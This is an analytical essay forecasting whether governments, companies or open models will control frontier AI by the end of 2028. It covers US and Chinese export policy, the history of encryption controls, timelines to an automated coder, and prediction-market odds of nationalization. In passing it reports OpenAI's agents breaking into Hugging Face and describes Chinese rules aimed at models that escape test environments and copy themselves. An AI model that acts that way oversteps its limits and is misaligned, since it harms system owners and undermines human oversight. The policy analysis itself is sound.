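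On 4 August, White House officials told leading AI companies at a private meeting that the new testing framework would not cover open-weight models. The Straits Times headline mentions only Chinese models, while Tech Policy Press describes an exemption for open-weight models in general. The body of the Straits Times article supports the broader reading, since it says the decision spared models that users can download and customise. The headline presumably mentions Chinese models because they were the strongest open models and the cause of the dispute. On this reading, the exemption covers any open-weight model from OpenAI, Nvidia or Moonshot, but not their closed models. Nobody outside the government can confirm this from the text, which was still secret in mid-October.

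The exemption did little to reduce the government's control over Chinese developers, who were never likely to send their models to Washington under a voluntary programme. It matters more for American developers, because a US company could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, though it would give up most of the revenue from a model capable enough to worry officials.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted compulsory reviews of both open and closed models, so the decision was a defeat for him. Like the letter, the Tech Policy Press article argues that a ban would be a terrible idea, but it sees no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce risk. The argument is persuasive as applied to American developers, because only testing before publication could still lead to a change in every copy, but it offers no way to make a Chinese developer take part.

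The US government has since moved towards controlling chips more than models. A national security strategy published in August named 15 critical technology areas, but its 24 pages do not mention open weights, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). In September Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI, which gave the White House a reason to avoid a new quarrel. The November rule on rented compute restricted how Chinese developers train their models but left Americans free to use those models. By early December the administration had not announced a ban on any named Chinese open model or an end to the exemption.

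At the end of August Z.ai published GLM-5.3, an open model that nearly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. The government reacted less strongly than it had in June, when it shut down closed models over the same kind of ability. The difference suggests that officials act when they are able to shut a model down.

### What happened to controls on encryption

Until 1996 the US government treated strong encryption programs as munitions and restricted their export. Corgea, a security software company, compares the controls on AI models to those restrictions. It says the encryption controls collapsed because the mathematics was public, so any determined adversary could build or buy strong encryption while American companies lost business.

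In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which people could legally take out of the country, scan and turn back into working software. The government relaxed its export rules in stages, and in January 2000 it allowed most encryption products to be exported freely.

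The controls had an effect before they collapsed. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold Americans a version with 128-bit encryption keys and gave foreigners one with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student found one in eight days by using spare time on about 120 computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same method would have been hopeless against 128 bits. For about five years, the rules weakened the software that most foreigners used, although anyone who cared enough could get PGP. The end of 2028 is less than five years away, so controls on AI could matter in that period even if they eventually fail.

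Before publication, model weights are easier for a government to control than encryption code was. A good programmer with a textbook could write an encryption program at home, but the weights of a frontier model have to come from training, and only a small number of organisations have the compute for that. A government that could influence all of them would have far more control over AI than it ever had over encryption.

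The legal comparison with encryption is less clear. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, considers governments' power to control intangible code settled since the encryption cases. But courts also accepted that source code could be protected speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. An appeals court panel ruled against part of the licensing system in 1999, and the government changed its rules before the case ended. Model weights are billions or trillions of numbers that no human can read as an explanation, so a developer probably has a weaker claim that publishing them is speech.

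Open models resemble encryption software mainly in that good versions exist outside the United States. American limits on encryption failed partly because foreigners could write their own. American limits on open weights would fail for the same reason, unless the Chinese government imposed limits too.

### Beijing as gatekeeper

Only China's government could quickly cut off the future supply of most of the world's best open models, and it could do so without taking over a company. The Cairo Review lists the tools it already has: compulsory registration of models, data rules, cybersecurity reviews, control over computing resources, Party channels and informal guidance. Informal guidance could be enough to delay a release, since a developer would have little reason to ask which law applied.

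Beijing has also restricted people and investment. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. That December, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI startup. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review, even though Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore.

In July, Chinese authorities were apparently considering restrictions on open models. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology made these concrete by proposing to add 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, and the draft would prohibit the export of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a note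 by a Chinese law firm.

A licence would be necessary for the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests.

| Test | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | No Chinese model released by 20 October |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 |
| Among the world's top ten in performance, use, safety or training efficiency, among other measures | Potentially many models, because the draft names no particular ranking |

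A developer could avoid the second test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. But a good model would probably still meet the third test by reaching the top ten on some list, and officials would have wide discretion over which lists count.

The prohibited category includes certain AI for attacking computer systems. Colville describes it as covering models that are very good at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments and copying themselves. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as technology that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems and meets set thresholds. Technology for finding vulnerabilities would need only a licence. A successor to GLM-5.3 might be illegal to publish under Colville's description, but might need only a licence under Akin's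 because it is a general-purpose model that is also good at hacking.

Much of the draft is reassuring to users of open models. It excludes technology that is already public, so Kimi K3 stays available. The ministry also promises simpler procedures for open-source AI, including "automatic" licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Colville asks whether these licences will be mere paperwork or a new means of control. They could be both, because even if every applicant got a licence, officials would learn about a release in advance and have time to object informally.

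One part took effect on 16 October and requires Chinese companies to register before they license any of the listed technologies abroad, sell them or let a foreign owner take control of them. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports, citing an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open release by 22 October. Approval in less than a week doesn't look like an attempt to stop publication. But two developers have now asked the government before publishing, and the others know that it expects them to do the same.

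Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 3 December. ChinaTalk points out that developers have an incentive to publish their largest models before the rules are final. They might therefore release more large models over the winter, but this would be weak evidence of Beijing's intentions for 2028.

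Beijing has good reasons to let publication continue. Openness brings Chinese developers users abroad and eases their shortage of chips, and a ban would hand those users to American companies. But officials also say they want to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. According to the state newspaper Global Times, in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they also want to keep core technology from leaking abroad. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, told The National, in *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), that the new controls would give Beijing more say over how much it exports and to whom.

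The last of these motives may be the most dangerous for open models. The draft restricts the transfer of weights, but it doesn't stop foreigners from using a Chinese model through a website, an app or the developer's servers. Beijing could cut off a foreign company that depends on servers in China, using the kind of power Washington used on Fable 5, but it couldn't do this to a company with its own copy of the model. As Chinese models improve, officials might decide that this power is worth more than the goodwill. Shivam warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft could make Indian businesses that use DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models uncertain about future releases.

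A complete halt to Chinese open releases by the end of 2028 still looks unlikely, because it would end a strategy that is working. The draft's exclusions suggest that officials know this. It is much more plausible that Beijing will let developers publish most models while quietly holding back a few, above all those that could be used to attack China's own networks. Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral would also keep publishing models, but none of them has lately matched the best Chinese open models. If Beijing held back only the strongest models, businesses would hardly notice, but open models could take years rather than months to match the best closed ones at hacking.

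## How the speed of progress changes the forecasts

The faster AI improves, the more reason a government has to take control of it and the less time it has to act. Forecasters who disagree about who will be in charge at the end of 2028 therefore often disagree about how capable AI will be by then.

If progress is fast, the powers that matter most are those officials can use at once. In June 2026 the Commerce Department got two models withdrawn within hours, but the FRONTIER Act's regular audits might start too late to matter by the end of 2028. Fast progress could therefore give a government a stronger veto without giving it command. Even the veto might come too late if AI took over most of a company's research months before outsiders found out.

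Fast progress would also help the leading companies, because an open model six months behind them would be further behind in ability. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that such a lag would make dangerous open models easier to cope with, because the closed models, if they were safe, could give people about six months' warning and help them prepare. That is less reassuring when progress is very fast, because faster AI progress doesn't make hospitals install software updates faster.

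Slow progress would give Congress time to pass a law and the European Commission time to finish a case. But officials would have less reason to take over a company, so slow progress favours regulation more than state control. It would also give open models time to become good enough for more jobs before closed ones moved far ahead.

An accident could prompt officials to act even if progress were slow. Participants in an older Metaculus workshop thought that meaningful US policy action before 2027 was unlikely, but that an AI incident would make it more likely. This roughly fits what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and members of Congress responded with a kill-switch bill. The bill has not become law.

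### When AI might automate its own development

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, forecasts when a leading company will have an "automated coder". It defines this as AI so useful that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. In its August update, the group moved its dates only slightly earlier.

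Its simplest method uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and would be reached in May 2028.

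The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4 on average, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and starting from 1.04 would delay the date to spring 2030. Both estimates are probably biased. Employees of an AI company may overrate its product, and METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study.

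The AI Futures Project also extrapolated from companies' revenue and from the length of tasks that AI can complete, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The AI Futures Project also compares real progress with the AI 2027 scenario. Its first assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), put progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70–90 per cent, but the group had dropped some older predictions, so the rise doesn't prove that progress sped up. At 75 per cent of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028.

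AI 2027 was already a demanding standard when it was written. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland expected a similar milestone, a superhuman coder, in 2030.

The group thinks the scenario's biggest error was its forecast of how much the public would care about AI. The survey the group used to measure this showed no increase, although the group suspects it was a poor measure. If it was a good measure, AI can advance at nearly the predicted speed without creating the political pressure that a government takeover would probably need.

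Other forecasts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), which surveys AI experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting, reported median dates of 2050 and 2047 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In June, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of February 2033 for the first "general AI system".

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Condition |
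|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 | Since August, the group has assumed that progress is as fast as is technically feasible |
| Brendan Halstead, another of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030; 80% by January 2035 | The same |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | This is the company's target, not a forecast |
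| Metaculus, June 2026 | A general AI system that can, among other things, assemble a model car | Median of February 2033 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that such AI exists |

These dates can't simply be averaged, because they refer to very different milestones. A company could automate its programming decades before AI outperformed good professionals in every office job. The institute's experts also gave only an 80 per cent chance that its condition would be met, so someone who held both median views would put the chance of such AI by 2050 at 40 per cent.

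The AI Futures Project's dates leave out delays that governments impose. Forecasters can use them to judge when officials might have reason to intervene, but if officials do, the real dates will probably be later. OpenAI's target is also uncertain, because the company will decide what counts as an automated researcher and its training pauses in 2026 may have delayed it.

Forecasters who agree about benchmark scores can still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that some people expect it later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, and describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the startup Mechanize.

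For a forecast about the end of 2028, the arrival of an automated coder or researcher matters more than the arrival of AI that can do every office job. A system that greatly sped up AI research could alarm officials even if it couldn't replace an accountant. The experts' median forecast of 2050 is therefore weak evidence against a government takeover by 2028.

### Forecasts of control itself

Forecasters have published few well-supported figures on who will control AI. Metaculus' question *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers any American AI company or project. A market on Kalshi, where people bet real money, requires "operational control" of a private company or project, according to PredictMarketCap (2026) and Octagon AI (2026).

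Several more questions come from Manifold, where people bet play money. *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* requires federal ownership or control of a major laboratory. *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* would also count the power to overrule the company's board on important decisions. The criteria in *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* include federal licences for large training runs and government approval of every foreign customer. CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* reports the odds from another Manifold market.

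| Question | Deadline | Chance | Date of figure | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of any US AI company or project (Metaculus) | End of 2028 | 20% | November 2025 | 82 |
| Ownership or control of a major laboratory (Manifold) | End of 2028 | 23% | September 2025 | 9 |
| Functional control of Anthropic (Manifold) | End of 2027 | 14% | April 2026 | 4 |
| Operational control of any private AI company or project (Kalshi) | End of 2029 | 37%, then 40% | March and June 2026 | Unknown; 419 contracts traded by June |
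| Nationalization of a top laboratory (CoinRithm) | 2030 | 65% | June 2026 | 39 |
| Soft nationalization (Manifold) | 2030 | 78% | September 2025 | 9 |
| Hard nationalization (Manifold) | 2030 | 47% | September 2025 | 9 |

The Metaculus figure is the most useful because it has the most forecasters and the right deadline, but it predates the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the June order. Kalshi's price is more recent, though its deadline is a year later. If the risk of a takeover were the same every month, a 40 per cent chance by the end of 2029 would mean about 31 per cent by the end of 2028. All of these figures predate the Accord and the November elections.

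The Kalshi price is based on very little money. Each contract pays $1, so the 419 contracts could pay out at most $419. In April the price fell nine points and recovered two days later for no known reason.

Much larger markets are also sometimes wrong. The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* reports that traders gave Flávio Bolsonaro roughly an 80 per cent chance of winning Brazil's presidential election, which he lost. A few such misses prove little, since events with an 80 per cent chance should fail to happen one time in five. The same markets gave the Democrats at least a 70 per cent chance of winning the US Senate, and they won it.

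The forecasts depend heavily on how nationalization is defined. One small Manifold market put soft nationalization at 78 per cent, 31 points above hard nationalization. Soft nationalization includes rules that might leave executives in charge of most decisions, so 78 per cent is not the chance of a government takeover.

Forecasts about licensing vary just as widely. In October 2025 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 10 per cent chance that the US government would have a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028, and a 25 per cent chance that a law, regulation or executive order would require safety checks before 20 January 2029. Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* stood at 44 per cent in April 2026, with 22 traders and a deadline of 2028. To resolve yes, it needs a policy that requires developers to have a licence for models above some threshold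 of capability or compute. Such a licence would be at least as strong as a veto over deployment, so the 44 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 10 per cent unless opinion shifted a great deal in six months.

These questions also leave out some of the government's practical power. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* counts only restrictions that a government legally requires before 2027. In June, five traders put the chance at 40 per cent. OpenAI's limits on GPT-5.6 presumably wouldn't count, because the White House only requested them. Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* (2026) covers similar action against another American model by the end of 2026. It had 23 traders and stood at 52 per cent in June.

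In March, traders on Kalshi put the chance that the US government would take a stake in OpenAI before 2027 at 20 per cent, according to Solflare's *Which companies will the US take a stake in before 2027?* Shares and voting rights count as a stake, but loans do not. The price on Polymarket, another exchange, was 16 per cent in July, with about $1,000 traded, according to Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in*. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that President Trump has since said he "might" take stakes in both companies.

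The figures on open models are the weakest. In February 2026 traders on Manifold gave a 72 per cent chance that open-source AI would remain at least a year behind closed AI, although most measurements in 2026 found a much shorter lag. Metaculus' *Before 2028, will powerful open-source AI be regulated more tightly* stood at 25 per cent in October 2024, with only ten forecasters, and would resolve yes only if the US passed a new law. The closest question to one about a ban on open weights is Manifold's *will 3+ prominent US politicians advocate for banning open-weight AI models?*, which covers calls for a ban rather than its enactment.

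An open Chinese model, Kimi K3, has already ranked first on a coding leaderboard. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts this as fulfilling its forecast that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, but notes that the model did not lead overall.

### An invented example

A forecaster can estimate the chance of state control from the chance of fast progress and the chance of state control at each speed. Here, "fast" means that a company has an automated coder by mid-2028, and "state control" means that the US government has operational command of a leading developer on 31 December 2028. The numbers below are invented.

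The forecaster puts the chance of fast progress at 40 per cent. If progress is fast, officials have a 50 per cent chance of noticing in time and, if they do, a 50 per cent chance of taking command. The chance that they take command is therefore 25 per cent with fast progress. With slow progress it is 5 per cent, so the overall chance is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 5, or 13 per cent.

| The one number that changes | Fast progress | Takeover if fast | Takeover if slow | State control |
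|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% | 5% | 13% |
| Fast progress is more likely | 70% | 25% | 5% | 19% |
| Officials notice in time only 20% of the time | 40% | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| Officials always act if they notice in time | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |
| A crisis is more likely even if progress is slow | 40% | 25% | 15% | 19% |

Two people who agree completely about the speed of AI progress could therefore put the chance of state control at 7 per cent and 23 per cent respectively, if they disagree about the government.

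Faster progress could make a state takeover less likely, because officials would have less time to act. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 2 per cent if progress is fast and 5 per cent if it is slow. Raising the chance of fast progress from 40 to 70 per cent would then lower the overall chance of a takeover from 3.8 to 2.9 per cent.

Whether officials can still veto releases at the end of 2028 probably depends less on the speed of progress, because they already exercised a veto in June 2026. If the chance that they still can were 60 per cent with fast progress and 50 per cent with slow progress, and fast progress had a 40 per cent chance, the overall chance would be 54 per cent. Raising the chance of fast progress to 70 per cent would add only three points.

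### Events that would separate the forecasts

Some events in the next two years would favour one of the three main forecasts over the others. The dates for open models assume that they stay four to seven months behind the best closed models.

| Date | Event | Which way it would point |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 January 2027 | Companies' first deadlines under the White House Accord | Governments, if officials penalise a company that misses one; companies, if they do nothing |
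| About 12 February 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force's 120-day period ends | Governments, if compulsory approval of models follows; companies, if the result is another voluntary scheme |
| January to April 2027 | An open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra at hacking | Open models, if one does; against them, if none has by the summer |
| December 2027 | Congress finishes the annual defence bill | Governments, if it includes a power to halt a model's use inside a company; companies, if it requires only reports |
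| March 2028 | OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher | Governments, if officials decide how OpenAI may use it; companies, if officials are merely told about it |
| July to October 2028 | An open equivalent of a system released in March 2028 could appear | Open models, if anyone can download it; against them, if the gap has grown |
| No fixed date | Beijing decides whether a developer may publish a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Open models, if approval is routine; governments, if officials hold back the strongest models |
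| No fixed date | US officials order another company to withdraw a closed model | Governments, if it obeys; companies, if it keeps selling the model while it sues; open models, if customers can switch to an equally good one |

OpenAI could miss its March 2028 target because its own executives delayed the work, which would not weaken the case for company control. If officials ordered the delay, it would support the forecast of government control, even though the public would see the same missed date.

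Another withdrawal order would be the most informative event, because it would show how much power each group has. When Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026, its customers could not download a model as good. If they can next time, officials may still be able to make the company obey, but its customers will lose much less.
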